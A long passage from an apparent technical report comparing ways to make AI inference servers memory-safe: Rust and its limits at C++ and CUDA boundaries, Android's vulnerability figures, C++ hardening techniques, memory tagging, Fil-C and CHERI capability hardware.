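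Anthropic's report did not name the virtual machine monitor because nobody had yet patched the flaw. On the same day, 7 April 2026, AWS announced an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, Amazon's open-source monitor written in Rust, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it (*CVE-2026-5747*, 2026). This is probably the same flaw, although neither company says so and AWS had already released a fix. Exploiting the Firecracker flaw requires administrator rights inside the virtual machine, and only an optional way of connecting virtual devices is affected. AWS says the flaw affected none of Amazon's own services.

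For AI serving, calls into C++ are a larger gap in Rust's memory safety than unsafe Rust. To call a C++ function from Rust, the programmer usually declares its name and argument types through a C-style interface, and the compiler doesn't check that the declaration matches the function. The C++ code then runs in the same process and can access the same memory. If it writes out of bounds, it can overwrite Rust's data, including the lengths used in bounds checks, and correct Rust code can then corrupt memory too.

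A thin Rust layer over a large C++ library still has the library's faults. For example, a Rust version of vLLM would still have PyTorch's failure to check array indices (CVE-2025-62164). The Rust layer could help only by checking the indices first or by running PyTorch in a separate process to contain any corruption, and a Python server can do both too.

CUDA adds a problem with lifetimes. Many GPU copies are asynchronous, so the call returns before the copy is done. The Rust borrow ends when the call returns, so the program can free or reuse the buffer while the GPU is still reading it. A careful wrapper holds the buffer until the GPU signals that it has finished, but the programmer has to write that logic, and the compiler can't verify it. The KV cache is in GPU memory, which Rust's CPU slices can't access, so a Rust server would copy cache blocks through this kind of call.

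### Google's Android data

Android provides the largest body of evidence on what Rust does for a mixed codebase. Around 2019, its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code, and mostly left the old C and C++ in place. Memory-safety errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, then fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the drop in share was not just the result of other kinds of flaw becoming more common.

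This decline isn't all due to Rust, since the figures cover the whole platform, including Java and Kotlin code. To compare Rust with C and C++ specifically, Vander Stoep uses vulnerabilities per million lines. He counts one potential vulnerability, the CrabbyAVIF near miss, in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. For C and C++, he cites historical data of close to 1,000 per million. That is about 5,000 times the Rust rate, which he reports more cautiously as a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

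He uses the same numbers to argue that unsafe Rust is not as bad as C. Four per cent of the 5 million lines, or 200,000, are unsafe. If those lines had flaws at the same rate as historical C and C++ code, they would contain about 200 flaws, but Google knows of one.

The effects on developers' work are smaller but still considerable:

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Changes that developers had to roll back (medium and large changes) | About one quarter as many |
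| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Revisions before approval (changes of similar size) | About 20% fewer |

If these figures hold elsewhere, they weaken the usual objection that safety slows a team down. But Android's developers had years of practice, and Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise explains much of Rust's improvement in review time between 2023 and 2024, so a team new to Rust shouldn't expect the full time savings in its first year. The figures also cover only the writing of new code, not the effort of replacing code that already works.

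### Does the thousandfold difference hold up?

A rate estimated from a single flaw is very uncertain, but even the upper end of the 95% interval, about 5.6 expected flaws, would be only 1.1 per million lines. Chance variation in the count therefore can't explain a gap this large.

The age of the code affects the comparison between Rust and C++. Google found that vulnerabilities decay exponentially as people find and fix them. After *t* years, a fraction e^(−*t*/λ) of the original flaws remains, where λ is their average lifetime. With λ = 2.5 years, the value in Google's simulation, five-year-old code has e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer flaws left than new code. Using lifetimes estimated in a study of open-source projects, the factor is 3.4. Android's Rust is mostly young, so based on age alone it should have more remaining flaws than old C++ does.

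But people have also had less time to find the flaws in young code, and the density counts only known flaws. With the same λ, they would find about a third of the flaws in the first year (1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.33). If the average line of Rust were a year old, the total number of flaws would be about three times the known number. Correcting for this would change the ratio by a factor of about three, far less than a thousand.

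The figure for C and C++ is the weaker half of the comparison. Even if every year from 2019 to 2024 had been as bad as 2019, Android would have had only 1,338 memory-safety vulnerabilities. At 1,000 per million lines, that many would come from about 1.3 million lines of code. Android must contain several times that much C and C++, because Google said in 2024 that most of the platform's code was still memory-unsafe. The figure must therefore include earlier years or flaws that Google caught before release, or cover only part of the code. Vander Stoep doesn't say which, and any of these would make it a poor match for a count of Rust flaws over a few recent years.

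A like-for-like ratio could well be in the hundreds or lower, but it is very unlikely to be near one. The counts for 2019 and 2024 alone total roughly 259, and Android would need more than a billion lines of C and C++ to bring that down to Rust's rate of 0.2 per million lines.

The choice of components is harder to correct for, because Google didn't assign languages at random. It used Rust in some of the most exposed places, such as the part of Quick Share that reads data sent wirelessly from other people's devices, and Chromium's developers replaced their parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust ones. Choices like these would make Rust look worse than it is. Other Rust components may be simple new services that would have had few flaws in any language. For the rollback and review figures, Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by a similar group of developers, many of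 whom write both languages, but that doesn't make the changes equally hard. A C++ change more often touches old code that much else depends on, which would cause more rollbacks in any language.

Google introduced other defences in the same years, including Scudo, more fuzzing (feeding a program many generated inputs) and several tools that detect memory errors on users' devices. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) argues that these can't explain the whole shift, because other projects that used them didn't see a similar change in their mix of vulnerabilities. The argument is reasonable, though the paper doesn't name any of those projects. Google also acknowledged in 2024 that its work on the unsafe code might explain why the results were better than its simulation had predicted.

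That simulation assumed a codebase that doubles in size every six years, with new development moving to safe languages over ten years. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing, because the old code became safer with age. Google therefore recommends making it easy for Rust and C++ to call each other rather than rewriting all the old code. Older code is safer only on average, as Triton's five-year-old stack bug showed. Chromium's replacement parsers suggest that old code is still worth rewriting when strangers can send it data directly, which in a serving stack would include image and video decoders.

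### Rust in today's serving stacks

Rust is already common at the edges of the stack. Besides tokenizers, Hugging Face used Rust, with Python bindings, to write its library for safetensors, a model-file format consisting of a JSON header and raw numbers. PyTorch says that loading a safetensors file can't run arbitrary code, and that a 100 MB limit on the header keeps a malformed file from exhausting memory. Most of this protection comes from the format, as with the move from pickle to JSON. Rust also makes a malformed header far less likely to corrupt memory in the parser.

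The safetensors library is also small enough to examine properly. Hugging Face, together with EleutherAI and Stability AI, ordered an outside audit that took two person-weeks, according to Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). No one could audit PyTorch's C++ core in that time. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the result allowed all three organizations to adopt the format as their default.

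Nvidia's Dynamo runs a layer above engines such as vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, and coordinates many copies of an engine across a cluster. Nvidia built it in Rust for performance and uses Python for extensions. Dynamo sends each request to a machine that already holds a matching part of the KV cache, and moves cache blocks between GPU memory, main memory, disks and remote storage. Rust suits this concurrent work. But Dynamo doesn't replace the engines, so the same Python, C++ and CUDA code still processes each request.

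Developers at Nvidia and Red Hat are writing Nova, a Linux driver in Rust for Nvidia GPUs from the Turing generation onwards. The Rust for Linux project expects drivers to benefit especially from Rust's ownership and lifetime rules because so much in them happens concurrently. Nova isn't ready for AI serving. In June 2026 Krummrich (2026), a Red Hat engineer on the project, accepted the patches that let Nova's graphics half call its core half. According to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*, Nova can now start the GPU's firmware on generations up to Blackwell, but CUDA support is still to come. The long-term aim is to replace Nvidia's current open-source kernel modules.

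Even a finished Nova would cover only the operating-system part of the driver. It is designed to leave much of the complexity to Nvidia's closed GSP firmware. Nvdriver, an independent Rust driver developed with AI assistance, has the same limit. Users must still extract the firmware and the user-mode driver from Nvidia's package, according to Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*.

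PyTorch's core, the engines' own C++ and CUDA code, the media libraries and the user-mode driver sit between these outer Rust layers. Four of the six memory errors in the earlier table were at this level. Triton's HTTP code would be the easiest of the faulty parts to replace, because it parses requests on the CPU and needs no GPU code.

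## How far can C++ be hardened without a rewrite?

Developers can stop most out-of-bounds accesses in existing C and C++ with little slowdown. Uses of freed memory are harder to stop, and few of the available techniques address data races. Even a team that prefers Rust needs these techniques for the C and C++ libraries that its Rust server calls. Google (2025) is retrofitting safety to its roughly one billion lines of C++.

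The table lists the main techniques in rough order of cost. The last two columns apply each one to the cache-block copy.

| Technique | Work needed | Slowdown | Stops a copy past the end of the buffer? | Stops a copy into a freed buffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened standard library | A compiler setting | 0.3% on average | Only if the code uses library types | No |
| Hardened allocator | Replacing the allocator | Depends on the allocator | Rarely | No, but makes it harder to exploit |
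| Bounds annotations (C only) | About an hour per 2,000 lines | 5.1% on average in benchmarks | Yes | No |
| Ban on raw pointer arithmetic, plus smart pointers | Changing the pointer code | None measurable in WebKit | Yes | Yes, for reference-counted buffers |
| Memory tagging | New processors | Depends on processor and mode | About 15 times in 16 | About 15 times in 16 |
| Separate process | Splitting the program | Start-up and copying | No, but limits the damage | No, but limits the damage |
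| Fil-C, a memory-safe compiler | Recompiling everything | 1.5 to 4 times slower | Yes | Yes |

None of these techniques checks which tenant owns a block, and most treat a KV-cache pool as a single buffer unless the programmer supplies bounds for each block.

### Checks in the standard library

The C++ standard library includes `std::vector`, a resizable array, and `std::span`, a pointer with a length, much like a Rust slice. Indexing either out of range is normally undefined behaviour. A hardened library first compares the index with the size and stops the program if the index is too large. For most projects, LLVM recommends the "fast" mode of libc++, its C++ standard library, which includes only security-critical checks that take constant time.

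Google turned on these checks in Chrome in 2022 and then made them the default across its server-side production systems. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports an average slowdown of 0.30%. The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, several of them over a decade old, and fixing them cut the rate of segmentation faults (crashes from invalid memory accesses) by 30%. The checks also disrupted an attack by Google's internal red team. The rollout took more than a year because Google ran its tests with the checks on and fixed hundreds of bugs before gradually enabling the checks in production.

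*Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale* (Dionne, Rebert and colleagues, 2025) gives a later count, which Sutter (2026) quotes in *C++26 is done (again)!*. Only five Google services had opted out of the checks entirely, and programmers had used the unchecked alternative in only seven places. These figures come from people who built or deployed the checks, but few performance claims are based on so much production code.

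The next C++ standard, C++26, includes a hardened library based on *Standard library hardening* (Varlamov and Dionne, 2025). It also ends undefined behaviour when a program reads an uninitialized local variable. Sutter says that recompiling existing code as C++26 is enough to make it safer. This is true of the change to uninitialized variables but too optimistic for the library checks, because Varlamov and Dionne let compiler vendors decide whether and how to offer the hardened mode. Their wording also permits a setting in which the program reports a failed check and continues, and its behaviour is then undefined again.

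C++26 failed its first international approval ballot, mainly because of objections to contracts, a feature for stating conditions that must hold before and after a function runs. The committee has since completed the text again for a second ballot. Teams don't have to wait for C++26, since all three major standard libraries already have their own hardened or debug mode.

Turning on the checks does nothing for the cache-block copy as it stands, because the function passes raw pointers to `memcpy`. The programmer has to use spans:

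```cpp
void copy_block(std::span<uint8_t> dst, std::span<const uint8_t> src,
                uint32_t i, uint32_t n) {
    auto from = src.first(n);            // checks n against the source
    auto to = dst.subspan(i, n);         // checks i and n against dst
    memcpy(to.data(), from.data(), n);   // unchecked, but now in range
}
```

With hardening on, `subspan` avoids the wrapping sum by checking that *i* ≤ *c* and *n* ≤ *c* − *i*, and it stops the program if either check fails. But a span doesn't own the memory it points to, so a span over a freed buffer passes both checks.

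The checks would do less for PyTorch than for Google's services, because much of PyTorch's numerical code reads and writes tensors through raw pointers. A hardened library checks the kind of vector access that went wrong in Ollama's C++ loader, but it would probably have missed PyTorch's sparse-array flaw. Varlamov and Dionne also left out library algorithms, such as those that copy one range to another, and the classes that describe the shape and layout of `mdspan`, the standard's nearest equivalent to a tensor. *More minor additions to standard library hardening* proposes extending the checks to more containers, algorithms and strings.

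Even perfect bounds checks would leave many memory-safety flaws exploitable, because bounds checks only prevent spatial flaws. Google analysed the memory-safety flaws that attackers exploited between July 2014 and December 2023 and found that 40% were spatial, though it couldn't classify 11% of them.

### Bounds annotations for C

FFmpeg is written in C, so it doesn't use C++ containers. For C code, Apple has extended Clang with a mode called `-fbounds-safety`, in which the programmer declares where the length of each buffer is stored. In the cache-block copy, only the signature changes:

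```c
void copy_block(uint8_t *__counted_by(c) dst, uint32_t c,
                const uint8_t *__counted_by(n) src, uint32_t i, uint32_t n);
```

The compiler then adds the run-time checks. Inside the function, it represents `dst + i` as a wide pointer, which also holds the buffer's lower and upper limits. The declaration of `memcpy` has annotations too, so the compiler inserts a check before the call that *n* bytes fit. The faulty test with the wrapping sum still passes, but the program stops before it copies anything. The compiler rejects the code if it lacks the bounds for an access.

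*Adopting -fbounds-safety in practice* (Olsson and Stefanski, 2025) estimates that adoption takes about an hour per 2,000 lines. At that rate, a million lines would take one engineer 500 hours, or about three months. Apple has annotated millions of lines of C, including image parsers and audio codecs, which resemble the media libraries in a serving stack. FFmpeg would be a good candidate, although it also contains hand-written assembly, which the compiler can't check.

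Clang's `-fbounds-safety` mode doesn't support C++, so it can't protect PyTorch's core. It is also easier to get on Apple's platforms than on Linux. Apple's *Eliminate bounds safety vulnerabilities in C and C++* (2026) presents it as part of Apple's development tools, Xcode. Clang's *Implementation plans for -fbounds-safety* describes adding it to the main compiler in stages, behind an experimental flag.

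### Checking once, before the loop

To copy one layer of the cache block in the earlier example, a loop that checks every index would make 32,768 comparisons, one for each two-byte number. If the function checks *i* ≤ *c* and *n* ≤ *c* − *i* before the loop starts, every index from *i* to *i* + *n* − 1 is in range and the comparisons inside the loop can't fail. If the compiler doesn't delete these redundant checks, the programmer can check the whole range once and use a raw pointer inside the loop. In Google's seven unchecked places, likewise, the code was correct but the compiler had difficulty analysing it.

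The measurements fit this explanation. Olsson and Stefanski report an average slowdown of 5.1% on two sets of benchmark programs, with results ranging from a 1% speed-up to a 29% slowdown. The slowdown for audio encoding and decoding was about 1%. Google cut its overhead from 0.35% to 0.30% by removing one unnecessary check. None of these tests directly compares checks at the start of a loop with checks inside it, and none covers a tensor runtime. But an inference server does most of its arithmetic on the GPU, so checks in the CPU code that prepares and launches GPU kernels should add very little overhead.

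When the data itself supplies the positions, as in a sparse array, the server has to check every position, because a single check at the start isn't enough. It can check arrays when they arrive from a client and skip those it built itself. Checking client arrays this way would have stopped the attack on vLLM's prompt embeddings.

### Restricting pointers and hardening the allocator

WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, has gone furthest in restricting C++ itself. Oliver Hunt of Apple described the work to the C++ committee in March 2026, in *Subsetting and restricting C++ for memory safety*. WebKit's developers turned a Clang warning into an error, so code can follow a pointer but can't index it or do arithmetic on it. All other memory access has to go through spans and containers from a hardened library, except in regions that programmers explicitly mark as unsafe. In less than a year,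 the rule covered 94% of WebKit's roughly four million lines of code, with no measurable end-to-end slowdown.

To manage object lifetimes, WebKit uses smart pointers, which count the references to an object and free it when the last one disappears. A function that uses such an object must hold a smart pointer to it locally or be guaranteed that its caller holds one. Developers applied this rule to 90% of the code in under a year, although they had to restructure some of it. PyTorch could adopt a similar rule fairly naturally, because it already counts references to tensors. In the cache-block copy, the function would hold a counted reference to the destination buffer, so no other part of the server could free the buffer during the copy.

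Hunt says WebKit's current rules would have prevented most of the engine's historical exploits, but he doesn't list them. The rules don't cover data races or changes to an object while other code still has a reference to part of it. For example, when a vector moves its contents to a larger block of memory, existing pointers to those contents become invalid.

An allocator can reduce the damage from lifetime errors without changes to the source code. Android's Scudo, with its guard pages, is one example. Dionne's *Security in C++* describes another, in which the compiler passes each object's type to the allocator, which keeps different types apart. An attacker with a pointer to a freed object then has difficulty getting an object of a different type into the same place. Separating types helps little with KV-cache blocks, which are all the same type, and a server that manages its own pool doesn't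 call the allocator for each block.

### Safe C++ or safety profiles?

C++ experts disagree about whether the language should go further. *Safe C++* (Baxter and Mazakas, 2024) proposed a safe subset with borrow checking like Rust's. The rival idea, safety profiles, would let programmers turn on rules that ban particular unsafe operations, much as WebKit has done.

Lifetime checking is the best argument for Safe C++. An ordinary C++ signature doesn't specify how long a returned reference stays valid, so a compiler that examines one function at a time often can't tell whether the memory still exists. Borrow checking puts that information in the signature and also prevents the vector problem and data races. But old code gets no benefit until someone changes it to follow the new rules, and a team facing that much work might choose Rust instead.

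Profiles are much easier to apply to existing code. WebKit's results show that this approach can work on a large codebase, though its developers needed a separate static analyser because C++ cannot express their ownership rules. A profile that covered only what WebKit covers would still provide less memory safety than Rust does.

The committee's safety subgroup decided in June 2026 to write a specification for profiles, aimed at C++29, according to Sutter. The committee has also begun a systematic review of every case of undefined behaviour in the language. In a 2026 committee paper, Bauman, Doumler and colleagues say the committee still lacks consensus on whether C++ should ultimately be a memory-safe language. A team hardening a server today can use WebKit's methods but can't yet rely on a standard.

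### Memory tagging

Memory tagging moves the check into the processor, so it also protects code that uses raw pointers. Arm's version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), works like this:

1. When a program requests memory, the allocator chooses a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. The processor stores this tag for each 16-byte granule of the block.
2. The allocator puts the same tag in the unused top bits of the pointer it returns.
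3. On every read or write, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the granule's tag. If they differ, it reports an error, either immediately (synchronous mode) or slightly later (asynchronous mode).
4. When the program frees the block, the allocator changes the tag on its granules so that old pointers no longer match.

The tags take 4 bits for every 128 bits of memory, an overhead of about 3%.

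If the tags are random, a stray pointer has a 1/16 chance of matching the tag of the wrong memory, in which case the processor misses the error. An allocator can help catch more ordinary overflows by always giving neighbouring blocks different tags. The cache-block copy with the wrapped sum starts writing four gigabytes away, where the tag could be anything, so it still has a 1/16 chance of going undetected if there is an allocation at that address.

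These odds are good for finding bugs but weaker against an attacker who can keep trying. If the server restarts after each crash and picks new tags, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts goes undetected is 1 − (15/16)^*k*, which passes 50% at 11 attempts and 95% at 47. However, each failed attempt crashes the server, which operators can notice.

An attacker who can learn the tags doesn't need to guess them. A server that prints a tagged pointer in an error message reveals the pointer's tag as well as its address. Apple and Arm developed an enhanced version (EMTE) in 2022 to address weaknesses in MTE, according to iTnews' *Apple adds "mercenary spyware" protection to new A19 chip*. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* combines EMTE in synchronous mode with secure allocators and measures to keep tags secret. Apple introduced this system in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone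 Air, where it protects the operating-system kernel and more than 70 other processes, according to The Hacker News (2025). Apple also supports it on M5 processors.

Most GPU servers have x86 processors from Intel or AMD, which don't yet offer an equivalent. The two companies are writing a joint specification called ChkTag (Evangelista, *ChkTag*). OSnews describes it as suitable for applications, operating-system kernels, hypervisors and firmware. Phoronix reports that Intel has started adapting Linux for future processors with ChkTag. Some GPU servers instead use Arm processors such as Nvidia's Grace. Tagging is optional in the Arm architecture, so operators need to confirm that their chip, firmware and operating system support it.

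Tagging would suit the CPU side of a tensor runtime because it requires few code changes. By default, a KV-cache pool allocated in one call has a single tag, so the processor doesn't catch a copy into the wrong block. If the server retagged each block before giving it to another request, the processor would catch about 15 in 16 uses of an old pointer. Each retagging would cover 4,096 granules per layer. This works only for blocks in main memory, because the CPU's tags don't cover GPU memory, where vLLM normally keeps its cache.

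### Separate processes and Fil-C

For media decoders, a team can accept that the library has flaws and limit what an attacker gains from them. The server runs FFmpeg in a separate, sandboxed process with no access to the network, most system calls or any files it doesn't need. The server sends this process compressed video and receives pixels. An attacker who exploited the heap overflow behind vLLM's video flaw would then control the decoder, but would need a second flaw to reach the model's weights or other customers' prompts. The server must still check the size of the decoder's output, and a decoder shared between customers could expose one customer's video to another.

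The overhead depends on how much data crosses between the processes. One uncompressed high-definition frame (1,920 × 1,080 pixels, three bytes each) takes 6.2 MB, so 32 frames take about 199 MB. Copying them at 10 GB per second takes 20 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time a large model usually takes to answer a question about a video. For very small jobs, the overhead can take longer than the job itself, as it did for Chromium's QR code generator.

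A tensor runtime is a poor candidate for sandboxing. It needs access to the GPU, the weights and the customers' data, so an attacker who takes over its process already has what the sandbox is meant to protect. The code that copies cache blocks has the same problem, because it has to run in a process that can write to the cache.

Fil-C is a compiler for C and C++ that checks every potentially unsafe operation and stops the program on any memory-safety error. Like CHERI, it associates each pointer with bounds, but it does this in software and keeps pointers at their usual 64 bits. A garbage collector reclaims memory only once nothing refers to it, and a program that uses a buffer after freeing it stops with an error. The Fil-C project claims that the compiler provides complete memory safety and that programmers can't turn the checks off. Data races can still produce wrong results, but Fil-C's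 *InvisiCaps* describes the bounds as thread-safe, so a race shouldn't let a program escape them.

Fil-C reduces speed and compatibility. Chugh (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 1.5 times in good cases and 4 times in bad ones. LWN found no noticeable slowdown in the command shell Bash, but called it nearly a best case because Bash spends most of its time running other programs. In *A simplified model of Fil-C*, corsix writes that the compiler makes sense for a large body of working C or C++ whose owners can accept a garbage collector and a large slowdown.

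LWN also notes that code compiled with Fil-C can't link with the output of other compilers, so every library in the program needs recompiling. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, already runs under Fil-C. A team couldn't do the same with PyTorch on an Nvidia GPU, because Nvidia distributes the CUDA runtime and user-mode driver only in compiled form. It could instead compile just a media decoder, such as FFmpeg, with Fil-C and run it as a separate process, so that only decoding slows down. The team would probably have to turn off FFmpeg's hand-written assembly, which would slow decoding further.

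## What does CHERI capability hardware protect?

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is an extension to a processor's instruction set that checks every memory access against the bounds of the pointer used. Like Fil-C, it stops out-of-bounds accesses in C and C++, but it does so in hardware and usually slows programs less. With help from the operating system, it also stops attacks that use freed memory, and it can divide a program into compartments that can't reach each other's data. Programmers have to recompile their code but usually change very little of it. The main obstacle is that no server processor used for AI is publicly known to have CHERI.

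### From pointer to capability

The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began the CHERI project in 2010. *CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes the 128-bit capability that replaces an ordinary 64-bit pointer. The address takes up 64 bits, and the rest hold the permissions (such as read, write or execute), an object type, and the lower and upper bounds of the memory the pointer may access.

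The two bounds alone would take 128 bits if stored in full, so CHERI compresses them relative to the address, in a format similar to floating point. Small objects get exact bounds, but allocators may have to pad large ones. A 65,536-byte cache block needs no padding if it starts at a multiple of its size.

Each capability also has a validity tag, a bit that the hardware stores outside normal memory. If a program overwrites any part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and the capability no longer gives access to anything. An attacker therefore can't send a pointer over the network as plain bytes and have the server use it.

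A program can derive a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one can't have wider bounds or more permissions. A function that receives a capability to one cache block can't turn it into a capability to the whole pool.

The cache-block copy from the first section needs no changes to its source code. Here is what happens to the wrapped sum on a CHERI processor:

1. The allocator reserves *c* bytes and returns `dst`, a capability whose bounds cover exactly those bytes.
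2. A request arrives with *i* = 4,294,967,280 and *n* = 32. The sum wraps to 16, so the faulty check passes.
3. The program computes `dst + i`. This changes the address but can't extend the bounds. If the new address is too far away for the compressed bounds to describe, the processor clears the tag.
4. `memcpy` tries to write the first byte. The processor finds an invalid tag or an address out of bounds and raises an exception before the write happens.

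Unlike memory tagging, CHERI's protection doesn't depend on chance or secrets. But with a KV-cache pool, the server has to narrow the bounds itself when it hands out a block. Compilers can similarly choose whether to narrow bounds to a data structure's individual fields, and Microsoft's security team expected strict bounds on fields to cause the most difficulty in existing code.

### Freed memory and compartments

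A capability to freed memory still has a valid tag and correct bounds. CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI, therefore puts freed memory in quarantine, as Metzger, Markettos and colleagues explain in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*. Before the allocator can reuse that memory, a sweeper finds all capabilities that point into the quarantine and clears their tags. The tags let the sweeper distinguish pointers from numbers that look like them. Until the sweep, an old pointer still works, but the memory it reaches hasn't been reallocated. The server's developers would have to trigger this process themselves for blocks in a KV-cache pool.

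Revocation accounts for much of CHERI's benefit. Microsoft's security team estimated that CheriBSD's default configuration at the time would have stopped about 31% of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. Adding automatic memory initialization raised the estimate to 43%, and adding revocation, assumed to stop 80% of uses of freed memory, raised it to the often-quoted two thirds.

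A compartment is a piece of software that starts with capabilities only to its own code and data, so it can reach nothing else unless another compartment passes it a capability. Compartments can share one address space, which lets them communicate with little overhead. Metzger and colleagues sent 10,000 messages between two CheriBSD processes in a shared address space, and the transfer time stayed constant as the messages grew, because each process passed a capability instead of copying the data. A video decoder in a compartment could hand over its 199 MB of frames the same way. Ordinary processes can also share memory, but only in whole pages, typically of 4,096 bytes.

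Compartments could also help keep tenants apart. If a server handled each tenant's requests in a separate compartment, with capabilities only to that tenant's cache blocks, a bug in one compartment couldn't reach another tenant's blocks. But the cache manager could still hand out the wrong capability, and the processor's checks don't cover blocks in GPU memory.

Sharing an address space also creates a risk because processors run instructions speculatively, before determining whether the program needs them. Morello, Arm's CHERI prototype, doesn't stop speculation at compartment boundaries. Metzger and colleagues propose a register to set such limits, but they could only simulate its overhead because they couldn't change the chip.

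### When a trap stops the service

A CHERI exception ends the process by default, so an attacker who knows which request triggers the bug can crash the server again as soon as it restarts. Restarting a server for a model with 70 billion two-byte weights means reloading 140 GB, which takes 28 seconds at 5 GB per second. CHERI provides the first of the four guarantees, no undefined behaviour from bad memory accesses, but not the second, no run-time errors. It also doesn't prevent data races.

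Compartments can limit the outage. If the trap occurs in an image decoder, the server can reject that image and start a new decoder, as long as its developers have written code to do so. A trap in the tensor runtime is harder to recover from, because every request in progress depends on the runtime.

### How much code has to change

In 2021, CHERI's developers ported about six million lines of C and C++, including a desktop environment, and changed about 1,560 of them (0.026%). Watson and colleagues compare the work to the move from 32-bit to 64-bit processors, and say the project has adapted more than 150 million lines in total. The ported server software includes the nginx web server and the PostgreSQL database.

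The share of changed lines understates the effort, because programmers first have to find those lines. The desktop port included only modest testing of the running programs. Sun, Singer and Wang (2025), in *Sweet or Sour CHERI*, had this problem with the SPEC CPU2017 benchmarks. A Perl interpreter didn't compile. The GCC compiler and a vehicle-scheduling program compiled but stopped with a CHERI exception, although both ran normally with ordinary pointers. Such an exception may come from a real bug or from harmless code that handles pointers in a way CHERI forbids, and programmers have to work out which.

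Programs that generate machine code as they run are harder to port. In 2024 the Chromium browser and the OpenJDK Java runtime still ran on Morello as ordinary, unprotected programs. PyTorch can also generate code at run time, so 0.026% is probably too low for it.

### What larger pointers cost

Sun and colleagues measured 20 C and C++ workloads on Morello, a 2.5 GHz, four-core chip that Arm built from its Neoverse N1 server core. They compared ordinary pointers with a mode in which every pointer is a capability, and with a third mode that keeps the 128-bit pointers but avoids the branch predictor stalls that occur on Morello when a program moves between regions of code with different bounds.

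| Program | Slowdown | Slowdown without the branch problem | Loads that fetch a capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, text generation | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Chess engine (deepsjeng) | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| SQLite database | 61% | 55% | 50% |
| Network simulator (omnetpp) | 87% | 74% | 61% |
| XML processor (xalancbmk) | 104% | 45% | 81% |
| QuickJS JavaScript engine | 166% | Not available | 57% |

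The maximum of 1.65× in the study's abstract appears to be only the added time, since QuickJS took 59.87 seconds instead of 22.51, or 2.66 times as long.

The third column mostly reflects the effect of doubling the size of pointers. A 64-byte cache line, the unit in which processors fetch memory, holds eight ordinary pointers but only four capabilities, so programs that use many pointers wait for memory more often. On this reading, pointer size causes up to 90% of SQLite's slowdown and 44% of the XML processor's. These are upper limits because the column also includes the effects of extra instructions for handling capabilities and of Morello's store buffers, which Arm designed for 64-bit values.

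llama.cpp mostly reads long arrays of weights, which contain no pointers, and its matrix multiplication even ran about 1% faster. This is encouraging for a tensor runtime, but in a GPU server the CPU spends much of its time on other work. vLLM's scheduler runs in a Python interpreter, which is more like QuickJS. The QuickJS test ran 18,612 short programs one after another, so it probably exaggerates the slowdown of a long-running server. The user would notice a slower scheduler only when the GPU had to wait for it.

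Newer RISC-V processors may do better. In a talk published by the CHERI Alliance (2026), an industry group that promotes the technology, developers of the open-source CVA6 core reported 1.09 instructions per cycle without CHERI and 1.02 with it, a drop of 6%. The drop may be partly due to a design choice that prevents the core from starting a branch and a capability operation in the same cycle. The developers see ways to close the gap and want to try 128-byte cache lines. However, run time also depends on how many instructions a program executes, and CHERI may increase that number.

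Watson and colleagues put the general overhead at 0–5%, and higher for programs that use many pointers. The llama.cpp result falls within that range, but the database and interpreter results on Morello are far outside it.

### Confining a GPU driver

GPU drivers are obvious candidates for compartments. Metzger and colleagues cite Google's finding that attackers exploited nine privilege-escalation flaws on Android in 2023 before fixes existed, and that four of them were in GPU drivers. Compiling the operating-system kernel for CHERI would stop many memory errors in a driver, but it wouldn't stop a driver that an attacker had altered before delivery. Two lines of code in such a driver could use its legitimate capabilities to give any process administrator privileges.

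Metzger and colleagues therefore moved Panfrost, a driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, out of the CheriBSD kernel. They built one version as an ordinary process and another as a CHERI compartment that shares an address space with the programs using the GPU. A small interpreter in the kernel handles urgent signals from the GPU. The kernel also keeps control of the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory the GPU can reach, because a malicious driver could otherwise use the GPU to copy any data on the machine. The driver gets a capability to most of the GPU's control registers, but its bounds exclude those for the page tables.

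| Added run time compared with the kernel driver | Ordinary process | CHERI compartment |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, average | 7.9% | 6% |
| Computing, worst case | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Graphics, average | 5.5% | 5% |

Most of the security gain comes from moving the driver, which also works without CHERI. The CHERI compartment reduces the overhead of the move, restricts access to individual registers, and adds bounds checks inside the driver.

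The added time is roughly the number of GPU kernel launches multiplied by a fixed delay. Programs that launch many short kernels and wait for each result slow down the most. A program can hide much of the delay by queuing the next launch before the current one finishes. An inference engine that generates one token at a time would need to queue or batch its launches.

The new kernel components total 4,511 lines and Panfrost has 3,209, so the kernel grew. The same change would shrink the kernel for a driver with millions of lines, especially since several drivers can share most of the new code. But nobody has shown this for a driver of that size. Metzger and colleagues left restarting a crashed GPU driver to future work, and their version of CheriBSD lacked revocation.

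### Checking an accelerator's memory accesses

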